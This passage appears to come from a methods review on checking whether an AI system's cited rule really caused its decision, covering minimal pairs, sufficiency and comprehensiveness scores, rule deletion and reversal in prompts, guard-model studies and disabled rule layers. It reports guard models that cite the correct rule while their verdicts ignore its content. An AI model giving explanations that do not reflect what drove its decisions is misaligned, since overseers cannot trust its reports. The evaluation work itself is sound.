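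The method assumes that each concept can change without affecting the others. But facts in real cases are related, so changing one at a time can produce a case that would never happen, such as a 22-year-old applicant with 30 years of nursing experience. The method asks for plausible values, which only ensures that each value is plausible by itself. A model's response to an impossible applicant may be weak evidence of how it treats real ones.

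In the hospital example, suppose a caller says "she hasn't agreed to this, but I'm worried about her". If the tester adds consent to the record and leaves the call alone, the record contradicts the caller, and the contradiction may affect the network's score. If the tester also removes the sentence, the case is coherent, but two things have changed, and removing the sentence may change the score by itself. A rule layer that reads only the record avoids this problem, but the network reads the whole call. The best calls to test are therefore those in which the caller never mentions consent, because the record can then change without contradicting anything. Reviewers can rate how believable each version is while they check it for unintended differences.

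### When the fact matters but the rule does not

As caller A showed, the rule and the learned judgment can respond to the same fact. Adding consent gets A the diagnosis but also lowers the learned score from 0.8 to 0.2, and the assistant would have refused A even without the rule. The change in decision is real and repeatable, so reruns and placebo edits won't reveal that the learned score changed too.

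The table adds two more invented callers, C and D, to A and B. D's words contradict the new record, which raises the score from 0.3 to 0.6, above the refusal threshold of 0.5.

| Caller | Learned score without consent | Learned score with consent | Result of adding consent | Result of disabling the rule instead | Was the rule necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | Discloses | Still refuses | No |
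| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | Discloses | Discloses | Yes |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | Still refuses | Still refuses | No |
| D | 0.3 | 0.6 | Still refuses | Discloses | Yes |

Adding consent gives the same result for A as for B, and the same result for C as for D, although the rule was necessary only for B and D. More runs, better placebos and more careful reviewers won't distinguish A from B or C from D, because the edit changes the input to both the rule and the network.

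A flip that clears the noise floor shows that consent affected the decision in some way. This rules out a refusal caused entirely by something unrelated to consent, such as a cue word that appears in both versions, but it doesn't show that the cited rule produced the refusal. If the refusal persists and the assistant has registered the new consent, the tester can conclude that something other than this rule was enough to cause the refusal of the edited call. For C, that other cause was already present in the original call. For D, the edit created it, so the tester can't conclude that the rule played no part in the original refusal.

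The seriousness of this confound depends on the rule. Most moral rules concern things that a well-trained model would take into account anyway, such as consent, harm and honesty, so editing those facts will usually change the learned judgment too. This is probably the normal case for a language model trained on a great deal of human writing about ethics. The confound is smaller when only the rule makes the fact important. Suppose the hospital's consent forms expire after 365 days. The tester can compare a caller whose form is 364 days old with one whose form is 366 days old. General caution about privacy gives little reason to treat the two differently, so if the assistant discloses information to the first caller and refuses the second, something in the system almost certainly encodes the limit.

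The 365-day limit could still come from the network rather than the written rule. If the assistant trained on past calls in which staff enforced the limit, it may have learned the number from those calls, much as the trading-ship models learned five clauses from worked examples without reading the Charter. To find out whether the written rule caused the decision, the tester has to keep the 366-day form in the record and remove or change the rule.

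## Scoring the cited facts by sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two scores from research on text classifiers, can detect changes too small to affect a flip rate because they use the model's probability instead of its verdict. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defined them for a benchmark of seven language tasks in which people had highlighted the passages that support each answer. Researchers call a passage offered as the reason for an answer a rationale. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes both scores as widely adopted.

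Each score compares the model's probability for its original decision on two versions of the input:

comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(rationale alone)

A high comprehensiveness score supports the explanation, because deleting the rationale made the decision much less likely. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score also supports it, because the model was almost as confident with the rationale alone as with the full input. A negative comprehensiveness score counts against the explanation, because the model became more confident without the rationale.

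### A worked example

Suppose the hospital replaces its assistant with a language model whose instructions contain one rule: "Give out no information about a patient who has asked for privacy." A man calls and asks for a patient's diagnosis. Her file shows that she has asked for privacy. The caller adds that he works for an insurer disputing her claim and wants the call kept off the record. The model refuses and cites the rule.

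The tester keeps the rule and the caller's question in every version, because without the question there would be nothing to refuse. The probability of refusing is 0.92 on the full case, 0.88 with the line about privacy removed, and 0.90 with that line kept but the caller's remarks about the insurer and secrecy removed. Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04, and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02.

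The cited fact is enough for a refusal, but so is the rest of the case. When two causes are each enough, each will always get a low comprehensiveness score, so the 0.04 doesn't show that the model ignored the privacy request. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives a real example in which a Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks and the annotator highlighted only one. The highlighted attack was fully sufficient for the classifier's verdict, but its comprehensiveness was 0.001.

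The table shows what each combination of scores supports when the model refuses the full case with probability 0.92.

| Without the cited facts | Cited facts alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | What the scores support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.02 | The refusal depended on the cited facts, and they were enough |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.57 | The refusal depended on the cited facts, but only in combination with others |
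| 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.02 | The cited facts were enough, and so was the rest |
| 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.57 | The rest of the case was enough, and the cited facts were not |

If the provider withholds these probabilities, the tester can use the share of refusals over repeated runs of each version, but small scores take many runs to detect. With 100 runs per version, the difference between 92% and 88% is about one standard error, which chance easily produces. With 1,000 runs per version, it is about three standard errors.

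### Averages and baselines

Many explanations consist of importance scores that an attribution method gives to every word, rather than selected passages. DeYoung and colleagues score these by deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words by importance and averaging the drops in probability. For example, drops of 0.02, 0.08, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.41 sum to 0.96. Their formula also counts the undeleted text as a sixth value, with a drop of zero, so the average is 0.96 / 6 = 0.16.

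A cited rule doesn't rank words, so this average can't be applied to it directly. A tester could have an attribution method rank the words of the call, but the average would describe that method's ranking, not the model's citation. The random baseline is more useful. On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that deleting words in the order given by the attribution method LIME lowered the probability by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.058 for a random order. The hospital tester can delete other passages as long as the privacy line, one at a time. If those deletions lower the probability of refusing by 0.03 on average, the score of 0.04 means very little.

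The model's default answer also affects the scores. In the Wikipedia data, a comment without an attack has nothing to highlight, and the classifier answers "no attack" even when the text is empty. An empty rationale therefore looks almost perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues correct for this with the null difference, which is the probability on the full input minus the probability on an empty one. Normalised comprehensiveness is the raw score divided by the null difference. For normalised sufficiency, the raw score is divided by the null difference and the result is subtracted from 1, so higher is better. Both are clipped to between 0 and 1.

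In the hospital case, the equivalent of the empty input is a prompt with the rule and the question but no facts. If the model refuses that prompt with probability 0.30, the null difference is 0.62. Normalised comprehensiveness is then 0.04 / 0.62 = 0.06, and normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.02 / 0.62 = 0.97. Both support the same interpretation as the raw scores.

But if the model refuses the bare question with probability 0.89, the null difference is now only 0.03. Normalised sufficiency falls to 0.33, and normalised comprehensiveness rises to 1.33, which is clipped to the maximum of 1 even though the model refuses nearly everything and no fact in the case matters much. A tester who reports normalised scores should therefore report the null difference with them.

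### Applying the scores to a cited rule

In the benchmark, the rationale is part of the text that the model judges. A moral rule usually isn't, so the tester has to treat the facts the rule names as the rationale and keep the rule's own text fixed as a separate input. If the tester deleted both together, they couldn't tell which one caused a drop.

If the rule names several facts, the tester should delete them together as well as one at a time. Shanklin and colleagues point out that when either of two facts is enough to produce the decision, changing them one at a time makes neither appear to matter.

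Rules that depend on something missing are harder to score. Under the hospital's original rule, "do not disclose without consent", the triggering fact may be that the record contains no consent, which leaves no text to delete. Deleting a recorded refusal wouldn't change the decision either, because the rule still applies when consent is unknown. A system that followed this rule perfectly would therefore get a comprehensiveness score of 0. The tester has to replace the fact instead of deleting it, which means writing a minimal pair and recording the probability as well as the verdict.

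The choice of replacement matters too. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method, proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, that chooses the reasons for a credit denial by comparing the applicant with an approved profile. The researchers' illustration uses a strong profile, at the 75th percentile of every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for one near the approval threshold, because the denial notice is supposed to explain why this applicant fell short. By the same reasoning, the hospital tester should put an ordinary valid consent on record, not a letter from the patient urging staff to tell the caller everything.

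The nearest published case to a cited rule comes from human rights law. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then used two methods to pick out the fragments of each case behind the prediction. One method, MaRC, learns which words it can blank out without changing the prediction. It scored 0.61 on normalised sufficiency and 0.78 on normalised comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random words.

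A legal expert then read only the fragments from ten cases, all involving the right to a fair trial or to private life. The expert found that MaRC's fragments neither supported a violation nor sufficed to establish one in seven of the ten cases. The same was true of fragments from the other method, ISR, in nine cases. Many fragments were broken phrases such as "stated that, based". The study was small, with ten cases and one assessor, but it shows that a rationale can score well on both measures and still give a lawyer no recognisable ground for applying the article.

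### Unnatural inputs

Deleting words produces text unlike anything the model saw in training, so a drop in its confidence may come from the strange input rather than the missing reason. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) raises this problem for sufficiency, where the model may receive only a few scattered words. If strange text makes a model unsure, both scores rise, so comprehensiveness looks better than it should and sufficiency looks worse. But a cautious hospital assistant might refuse any garbled call, which would push both scores down, so the tester can't assume that the error runs in one direction.

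Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, respond by deleting only part of the information in each word. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and their soft versions of the scores randomly set some of those numbers to zero according to the word's importance. A word with importance 0.8 keeps about 80% of its numbers in the sufficiency test and about 20% in the comprehensiveness test. The researchers compared rankings from five attribution methods with random rankings and counted how often each score rated the attribution method's ranking better. The soft version did so more often than the ordinary version for both comprehensiveness (52.9% versus 39.4%) and sufficiency (46.2% versus 34.9%).

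That is an improvement, but even the best figure is barely above half. Ties count as failures, and clipping the scores at zero can produce ties, which may explain part of the shortfall. The test also assumes that the attribution methods are better than chance. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) reports soft and ordinary scores side by side, so readers can see whether a conclusion depends on the kind of deletion.

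The soft scores add little when the explanation is a cited rule. They require access to the model's internal values, and their advantage comes from importance scores, which a citation doesn't provide. If every cited word has importance 1 and every other word 0, the soft version keeps or erases whole words, just as ordinary deletion does.

Another response is to retrain the model on shortened text, so that short inputs are no longer unfamiliar. When Carton and colleagues did this with human-chosen rationales, accuracy on rationale-only text improved in four of six tasks, clearly in one, which suggests that some of the lost accuracy came from the unfamiliar format. But retraining produces a different model, so its accuracy shows how much information the cited facts contain, not whether the original model used them when it refused the call.

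The hospital can remedy this in practice by deleting whole sentences, checking that the remaining call reads naturally, and comparing the result with equally natural deletions elsewhere. When the text is the model's own written reasoning, a tester with access to the model's internals can also leave it in place and block the model's attention to it, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) builds a necessity measure this way.

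### Length

Longer rationales have an advantage on both measures. A rationale that includes the entire input gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0 and the highest available comprehensiveness score. An assistant that cites "the circumstances of the call" would therefore do very well on both, even though the citation doesn't explain the decision.

Several researchers control for length by fixing it. DeYoung and colleagues cut each ranking off at the average length of the human rationales for that task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* removes the same number of distinct tokens (words or pieces of words) for every explanation it compares. It also counts changed decisions instead of lost probability. By this measure, the cited fact in the hospital example scores zero for comprehensiveness and full marks for sufficiency, because the model refuses all three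 versions.

To detect padding inside a rationale, which a length limit doesn't reveal, Carton and colleagues drop a random share of the rationale's words, return them to the rest of the text, and recompute both scores at increasing shares. If sufficiency barely worsens, some of the words were surplus. Comprehensiveness then falls quickly if the returned words support the decision by themselves, which means the rationale was repetitive, and slowly if they were irrelevant. Human rationales for movie reviews were mostly repetitive. A tester could use the same procedure on a long citation that lists six facts, dropping facts instead of words.

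Scores from different models are not comparable either. Carton and colleagues found that human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model they tested, than for much simpler models in five of six tasks. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) reports that the lowest and highest possible values of the averaged scores differ from model to model. Rescaling the scores to those limits changed which models looked most faithful but mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods. Raw scores of 0.30 and 0.20 therefore don't show that one vendor's assistant cites its reasons more faithfully than another's.

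### When the measures disagree

Even with natural inputs and equal lengths, different measures can favour different explanations. Shanklin and colleagues construct a case with four facts. The model's probability for its decision is 1.00 with all four, and removing each fact separately lowers it by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Three explanations each give every fact an importance value, and the facts with the two highest values count as cited. The last column of the table gives the average squared error when those values are used to predict the effect of removing each fact separately. The figures come from their paper, rescaled to probabilities.

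| Facts cited | Cited facts alone | Without the cited facts | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Prediction error (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.064 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.070 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. Removing fact 1 or fact 2 alone affects the decision more than removing any other single fact, but the two together support almost none of the decision without the others. The example has no noise or strange input, so better data would not settle which explanation ranks higher.

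The same thing happens with real classifiers. Namazov and colleagues found that MaRC beat ISR on both normalised scores. But ISR beat MaRC when they controlled for length by deleting a small fraction of the words each method ranked highest, retraining the classifier, and measuring the loss of accuracy.

Shanklin and colleagues sort eight published criteria by what they require of an explanation. Some require correspondence, meaning that the importance values should predict how the model's score changes. Others, including comprehensiveness, require dependence, meaning that altering the cited facts should lower the score. Sufficiency is among those that require retained support, meaning that the cited facts should keep the score high without the other facts, or that altering the other facts should not change the score.

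"I refused because she asked for privacy" could mean that the refusal depended on her request or that the request alone was enough to support it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice has to be justified by the explanation's subject, the rules that govern it, and its purpose. If the assistant tells a patient's son about her privacy request so that he can ask her to lift it, the explanation helps him only if the refusal depended on the request, so comprehensiveness is the relevant score. An auditor may only want to know whether the model will refuse whenever a patient has asked for privacy, however innocent the caller sounds. Sufficiency is closer to that question, though one call can't answer it.

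### The rule and the facts

Neither score can show that the model applied the rule, because the tester changes only the facts, as with a minimal pair. A model that ignores the rule but has learned to turn callers away whenever a record mentions privacy could score as well as one that applies the rule.

The scores can still provide evidence against a citation. The hospital's privacy rule has no exceptions, so a model that applies it should refuse whenever the record contains a privacy request, even if the caller is polite and has a good reason to ask. Suppose we remove the suspicious remarks and keep the privacy line, and the shortened call still reads naturally. If the model then refuses only 35% of the time, it is not applying the rule reliably. A low comprehensiveness score is much weaker evidence against the citation, because a model that applies the rule faithfully may also have learned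 to refuse insurers who want their calls kept off the record.

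## Removing or rewriting the rule in a model's instructions

Editing the facts of a case affects both how the rule applies and the model's learned judgment. When a language model receives its rules as text, a tester can instead edit the rule and leave the case unchanged. This isolates the rule less cleanly than disabling a separate rule module, because the model reads the rules and the case together. But any change in the decision beyond normal run-to-run variation must come from the edit.

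Suppose the hospital's language model now has ten written rules. One is "Give out no information about a patient who has asked for privacy." Another requires it to answer questions from people on a patient's contact list unless a different rule forbids it. A patient's sister, who is on the list, asks for the diagnosis. The patient has asked for privacy, so the model refuses and cites the privacy rule.

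| Edit | What the edited list requires | What the edit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all ten rules | Nothing in particular | Whether the refusal needed any of the written rules |
| Delete only the privacy rule | Answer the sister | Whether the refusal needed this rule |
| Reverse it: "A request for privacy does not limit what people on the contact list may hear" | Answer the sister | Whether the decision follows the rule's content |
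| Replace it with "Never give out a staff member's home telephone number" | Answer the sister | The same as deletion, with the number of rules held constant |
| Add "unless the caller is on the contact list" | Answer the sister | Whether the model applies the rule's conditions or reacts to the word "privacy" |
| Delete a rule about parking | Refuse | How often any deletion changes the decision (a placebo) |
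| Put the ten rules in a different order | Refuse | Whether a rule's position affects the decision |

As with minimal pairs, the tester should fill in the middle column before running anything. In the guard-model training data that *SingGuard* (2026) describes, rules become wider or narrower, gain exemptions or change priority, and each edited example gets a new correct label based on the edited policy. In the hospital, if the list also says "Discuss diagnoses only in person", the model should refuse the sister with or without the privacy rule, so an unchanged refusal isn't evidence that it ignored the privacy rule. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of policies that guard models read at run time, similarly requires each exception to name the rule it overrides, which must be one the conversation violates, and to leave the original rules unmodified.

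### Deleting one rule or all of them

*LPG* tested both kinds of deletion on Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose language model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and then on, and on DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to judge messages against user-written policies. For messages that violated a policy, the researchers deleted only the rules each message broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict. The verdict flipped to safe in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B without reasoning, 82% for the same model with reasoning, and 36% for DynaGuard-8B. The specialised model therefore responded least to losing the rules that were supposed to justify its verdict.

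When the researchers deleted the whole list, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points. The F1 score, which combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are right, had been 27% for Qwen3-4B, 55% for the same model with reasoning, and 57% for DynaGuard-8B. It fell below 6% for all three because, without a policy, they called almost everything safe.

Deleting every rule was the less informative test. A guard model with no rules has nothing to judge against, and "safe" is its default answer. DynaGuard-8B therefore appears to depend on its policy as much as the other models do, although deleting only the relevant rule often left its verdict unchanged. Deleting every rule also can't show which one mattered. The test is more useful when the decision stays the same. If the hospital's model still refuses the sister with all ten rules gone, the refusal did not need the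 privacy rule or any other rule on the list.

Some flips in the three rates may have come from shortening the list, since the researchers did not run a placebo deletion. The paper also doesn't explain how the rates count violations that a model missed even with the full policy. Qwen3-4B probably missed many, given its low F1 score, and deleting a rule can't reverse a flag that the model never raised. A tester should count only cases that the model flagged, or refused, with the original rules in place.

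The paper suggests that specialised training weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. That is plausible, but DynaGuard-8B is also larger than Qwen3-4B and has a different history, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

### Reordering the list

Reordering the rules doesn't change what they say, so it shouldn't affect any decision unless the order indicates priority. *LPG* tested the original, reversed and random orders on GuardSet-X, a benchmark in which a single rule determines each correct verdict. The test included another guard model, GuardReasoner-3B.

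| Model | Flipped to safe after losing the violated rule | Verdict unaffected by reordering | Accuracy in the original order | Accuracy after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 79.6% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% | 89.1% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 74.2% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | Not tested | 65.7% | 60.7% | 67.1% |

Between 11% and 34% of verdicts changed although the policy still meant the same thing. GuardReasoner-3B became more accurate after reordering, so the original order was not always the best one. The large standard deviations of the consistency rates, 31 to 47 points, add nothing to the averages, although the paper treats them as evidence that verdicts flip arbitrarily. Each verdict either stayed the same or didn't, and a yes-or-no measure that averages 80% always has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40 points.

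A model that ignored its rules would give the same verdict in every order, so consistent verdicts after reordering are not evidence that a model reads its rules. DynaGuard-8B kept 87% of its verdicts when the rules were reordered, but it also often kept them when the relevant rule was deleted. The reordering and deletion results aren't directly comparable, though, because the scores reported for the deletion test match those for a different benchmark, DynaBench. For the hospital, the tester should run the deletion, the placebo deletion and the reordering on the same calls.

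### Reversing or replacing the rule

When the rule is deleted, the model can fall back on its learned judgment. Reversing the rule puts the text in conflict with that judgment, so it is a harder test of whether the text controls the decision. But the reversed rule is also a new instruction with its own effects. If the model answers the sister after reading that privacy requests don't limit what she may hear, it may be following that sentence. It might still have refused her with no privacy rule at all, so the changed answer doesn't show that the original rule was necessary.

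In an example from *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company has kept some for 400. A guard model correctly flags the violation, but it also flags the same case when the researchers remove the rule or replace it with an unrelated one. They call this rule blindness. Across the guards they tested, deleting, shuffling or replacing the rule did not change detection accuracy. Some of those guards have a fixed set of safety categories and never receive the rule, so their results only show that they are unsuited to checking compliance with a supplied rule.

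*LPG* introduced a guard model that receives the policy and is trained to name the violated rule in every "unsafe" verdict. Sadhu and colleagues found that it cited the correct rule's position 91–95% of the time, yet its verdicts barely changed when they swapped that rule for a permissive counterpart. The model could identify the rule that covered a case without letting the rule's content determine the verdict, so an audit that checked only whether it cited the right rule would have missed the problem.

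Benchmarks can hide a detector's failure to use the rule. Sadhu and colleagues checked seven public ones with a simple model given the words of each case but not the policy. On DynaBench it scored 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They judged four of the seven unable to show whether a detector uses the rule. Their remedy was a benchmark that pairs each of two rules with each of two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the answer. For example, one rule could require a company to delete data within 90 days and the other to keep it for at least 90 days. One company keeps its data for 400 days and another deletes it after 30. Each rule makes one company compliant and the other not, so a detector that ignores the rules gets only half the cases right. None of the fast detectors avoided the problem, but step-by-step reasoning did, which is consistent with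 Qwen3-4B's higher flip rate when it reasoned.

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to images. A policy for medical education might allow nudity in a clinical photograph that a family-safe policy blocks. They tested 265 images with 2,000 prompts. For the answer key, three vision models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a medical setting, and code applied the policies to those facts. The researchers then paired prompts that had the same image but different correct verdicts. Their Policy Shift Score counts a pair only if the model gets both verdicts right.

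| Model | Average F1 | Average Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

A model that tossed a coin for each verdict would get both right about 25% of the time. GuardReasoner-VL-3B scored 3.2, which suggests that it usually gave the same verdict under both policies, despite its respectable F1 score. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, the researchers' own model, did best, partly because they trained it on matched pairs of this kind. Its score shows that small models can learn to respond to the policy text.

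*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) uses a helpful set of controls, although it applies them to the warnings an AI agent receives and not to written rules. The controls include an empty warning, an irrelevant text, filler and a full reversal, which changes the risk judgment, the guidance and any numerical score together. The hospital tester should likewise change any text that depends on the privacy rule when reversing it. If the reversed rule sits under the heading "When to refuse", or another rule refers to "the privacy restriction above", the prompt contradicts itself and the result is hard to interpret.

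### When deleting the rule changes nothing

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested eight language models on decisions about loans, grade appeals and emergency triage. In one case, an applicant with a credit score of 672 asks to refinance a mortgage, and the rules require at least 680. The models saw this case with either an emotional story of hardship or a neutral passage of similar length. The rules also declared personal narratives inadmissible. The researchers then deleted those exclusion rules, and in half the conditions they also moved the story from its own labelled block into the facts of the case.

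| Exclusion rules | Place of the story | Change in approval rate due to the emotional story | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Separate block | −0.8 points | −4.3 to +2.6 |
| Present | Among the facts | +1.1 points | −2.5 to +4.8 |
| Deleted | Separate block | −0.3 points | −3.8 to +3.1 |
| Deleted | Among the facts | +2.4 points | −1.1 to +5.8 |

Averaged over both placements, deleting the rules changed the effect of the hardship story by 0.9 points. If a model had cited the exclusion rule as its reason for disregarding the story, it would have been citing a rule that made almost no difference.

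The models were still using other parts of their instructions. When the researchers changed the facts enough to require a different decision, such as by raising the credit score to 700, the models responded correctly in 82% of cases. In a separate test, three models made every decision correctly with unusual thresholds, such as a minimum credit score of 723, that they are unlikely to have learned in training. Seven of the eight models also complied with an added line telling them to approve regardless.

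The exclusion rule was probably redundant. A hardship story doesn't change a credit score, so the threshold rule already excludes it, and training may also have taught the models to disregard irrelevant appeals in tasks like this one. The condition that deleted the rules but kept the story in a separate block has another problem. The baseline labels that block inadmissible and tells the model to ignore it, and the label apparently stayed when the rules were deleted. Moving the story among the facts removed this second statement of the rule, so the last row is the better test. A tester should search the whole prompt for other statements of a rule before deleting it.

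The study doesn't rule out a modest effect. Chun and Elkins treat changes within 3 points as negligible, and all their estimates fall inside that range, but the last interval extends to 5.8. Deleting the rules also raised the share of responses that failed to follow the assigned role, from 5.5% to 10.6% with the story in its own block and from 7.8% to 12.4% with the story among the facts. The approval rates cover only valid responses.

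Changing a rule can have a real effect even when most verdicts stay the same. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. The shortest prompt had 242 words of label definitions, and the longest had the full policy of about 3,000 words. Within each model, 95–96% of verdicts stayed the same as the policy text changed. Yet on a random sample of posts, detailed rules roughly halved the share that models flagged.

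Both results can be true because most posts are harmless. Suppose a model flags 80 of 1,000 posts with the short prompt and 40 of the same 80 with the long one. Its flagging rate has halved, but 96% of its verdicts are unchanged. The relevant cases for testing a cited rule are those where the model cited it. The hospital tester should therefore report the flip rate among refusals that cited the privacy rule, since a rate over all calls would include thousands of questions about visiting hours.

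Majumdar and colleagues also asked the models to quote the policy text behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. Of the policy's 177 rules, Gemma 4 never quoted 50%, Qwen3.5 never quoted 48%, and 40% appeared in neither model's quotations. Some of the unquoted rules may not have applied to any post, so the models didn't necessarily ignore them. The models gave the quotations after their verdicts, so a quoted rule may not have influenced the verdict. Only the researchers' edits to the policy test whether its text influenced the verdicts, and those edits added whole blocks of text without deleting individual rules.

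If the verdict stays the same after one rule is deleted, the model may not have read the rule, training may have already taught it the same norm, or another rule may cover the case. In each case, the result is enough to reject the claim that the written rule was necessary, provided that the edited policy required a different decision and the test had enough runs to detect a change. Further tests are needed to tell whether the rule was redundant or ignored. Reversing the rule can help, because a model that then switches to disclosure must have read the new text. If it keeps refusing, it may have missed the change, or it may have read the permission and still refused because of its training.

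### Principles that exist only in trained weights

If the hospital's model learned "respect a patient's request for privacy" in training, the equivalent of deleting the rule from the prompt is to train a second model without that principle and give both models the same calls. Writing the opposite rule in the prompt instead tests how far instructions can override training.

The trading-ship study by Baines and colleagues compared two copies this way, but they differed by the entire seven-clause Charter. To test whether a cited clause caused a decision, a researcher would need a third copy trained on the Charter with only that clause removed, and another copy for each further clause.

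The cost of retraining a model without a particular rule depends on the model. *LPG* describes fine-tuning a guard model with 4 billion parameters on about 40,000 examples, using four A100 graphics processors. A company could repeat training on that scale without the rule. For a large general-purpose model, usually only the developer has the data and computers to do this. The developer can save money by starting both copies, with and without the rule, from the same partly trained model and varying only the last stage of training, but that removes only what the model learned in that stage. If the model had already absorbed the norm from ordinary writing about medicine, both copies will have it.

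Researchers also have to remove the principle from everything derived from it. Claude models, for example, use Anthropic's constitution to write training conversations and rank responses. Deleting a clause from the constitution while keeping the old conversations and rankings would leave much of the clause's influence in place. Regenerating them removes that influence but may also change how the data treats other subjects.

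Two models with different training may also differ in abilities unrelated to the principle. Chun and Elkins tried their decision task on a model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. It failed to produce a valid response 68.3% of the time, against 0.2% for instruction-trained models, so its decisions were hardly comparable with theirs. Majumdar and colleagues compared Llama Guard 4, a specialised safety model, with the general model it came from. On random posts, the safety model had an F1 score of 0.14, against 0.44 for the general model. Giving the safety model Bluesky's policy raised its score only to 0.24. This comparison measures the effect of the safety training as a whole, so the difference can't be attributed to any single principle.

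Even extra training on relevant examples can make a model perform worse. Song and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had an average F1 of 72.9 after its first training stage. A second stage on matched policy examples raised the score to 76.9 when the training explicitly compared the two verdicts in each pair, but lowered it to 59.2 without that comparison. A control copy could therefore behave differently because its training went worse, even if the missing principle was irrelevant.

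Training also introduces random variation, so two copies trained on identical data can disagree on borderline cases. The researcher should train several copies with the principle and several without it, then compare the difference between the groups with the differences within each group. This serves the same purpose as a placebo edit but requires several times as much training.

If the copies trained with the principle reliably refuse the sister and the copies trained without it reliably answer her, training on the principle caused the difference. The model still may not use the principle when she calls, because the same training could have produced a habit of refusing whenever a record mentions privacy. If both groups refuse, the rest of the training was enough to produce the refusal. The original model may still use what it learned from the principle, since the copies trained without it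 could have reached the same decision in another way.

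## Disabling the rule layer and reading its execution trace

A rule in a separate layer is easier to remove than one in a prompt or in trained weights, because a tester can switch the layer off without changing the learned component. The layer can also record its own steps. How much a tester learns from disabling the layer or reading this record depends on how the layer and the learned component connect, so the tester needs to know the path from the incoming message to the final action.

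### From a message to an action

The imaginary therapy assistant runs on GRACE, a design by Jahn and colleagues that handles each message in three steps.

A moral module first converts the message into facts that its rules can use, such as "this location is private" or "harm is foreseeable". Each rule links one kind of fact to one kind of action, and the rules' ranking settles conflicts where possible. The module then outputs a list of permitted types of action, such as "report the risk of harm", and can include the reasons.

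A decision-making module then chooses a specific action. This module can be almost any learned agent, including a language model. It receives the list and the patient's original message, and looks for the action within the list that best serves its goal.

Finally, a guard checks the proposed action against the list. If the decision-making module proposes dialing a number to report the danger, the guard can reject the call because the number doesn't belong to an emergency service, and the module has to choose again. In some settings the guard can only estimate whether an action will achieve what the list permits.

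GRACE has two prototypes, but Jahn and colleagues leave the evaluation to later work. An earlier paper from the same group, *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024), shows more exactly how rules can restrict individual moves. It describes a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. If the robot moves onto a square where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the river. One rule requires it to wait when a person is on the bridge, and another requires it to rescue anyone who is drowning. At each step, a program called a shield removes moves that are incompatible with the rules from the robot's options.

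Suppose someone is drowning and another person is blocking the bridge. The rescue requires the robot to move down onto the bridge, but the waiting rule forbids it. If neither rule outranks the other, the program picks one at random. If it picks the waiting rule, the robot can do anything except move down. If a human judge then objects that the robot should have rescued the drowning person, the program ranks the rescue rule higher from then on.

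Without a ranking, the robot picks at random, so in the same situation it could wait and cite the person on the bridge in one run, then attempt the rescue and cite the drowning person in the next. A tester who had changed something between the two runs might mistake that change for the cause of the difference. Fixing the random seed or comparing many runs addresses this problem.

### On, off and shadow mode

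The tester runs the same cases three times. With the rule layer on, the system works as it does in deployment. With the layer off, the learned component receives no list of permitted actions and nothing blocks its choice. In shadow mode, the layer applies its rules to each case and logs its verdict, but the verdict doesn't affect the action. In all three runs, the tester also logs what the learned component would have chosen by itself.

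The off run and the shadow run should produce the same actions, because they differ only in whether the layer keeps a log. If their actions differ more than the actions of two identical runs do, the layer is influencing the learned component by a route the tester has missed.

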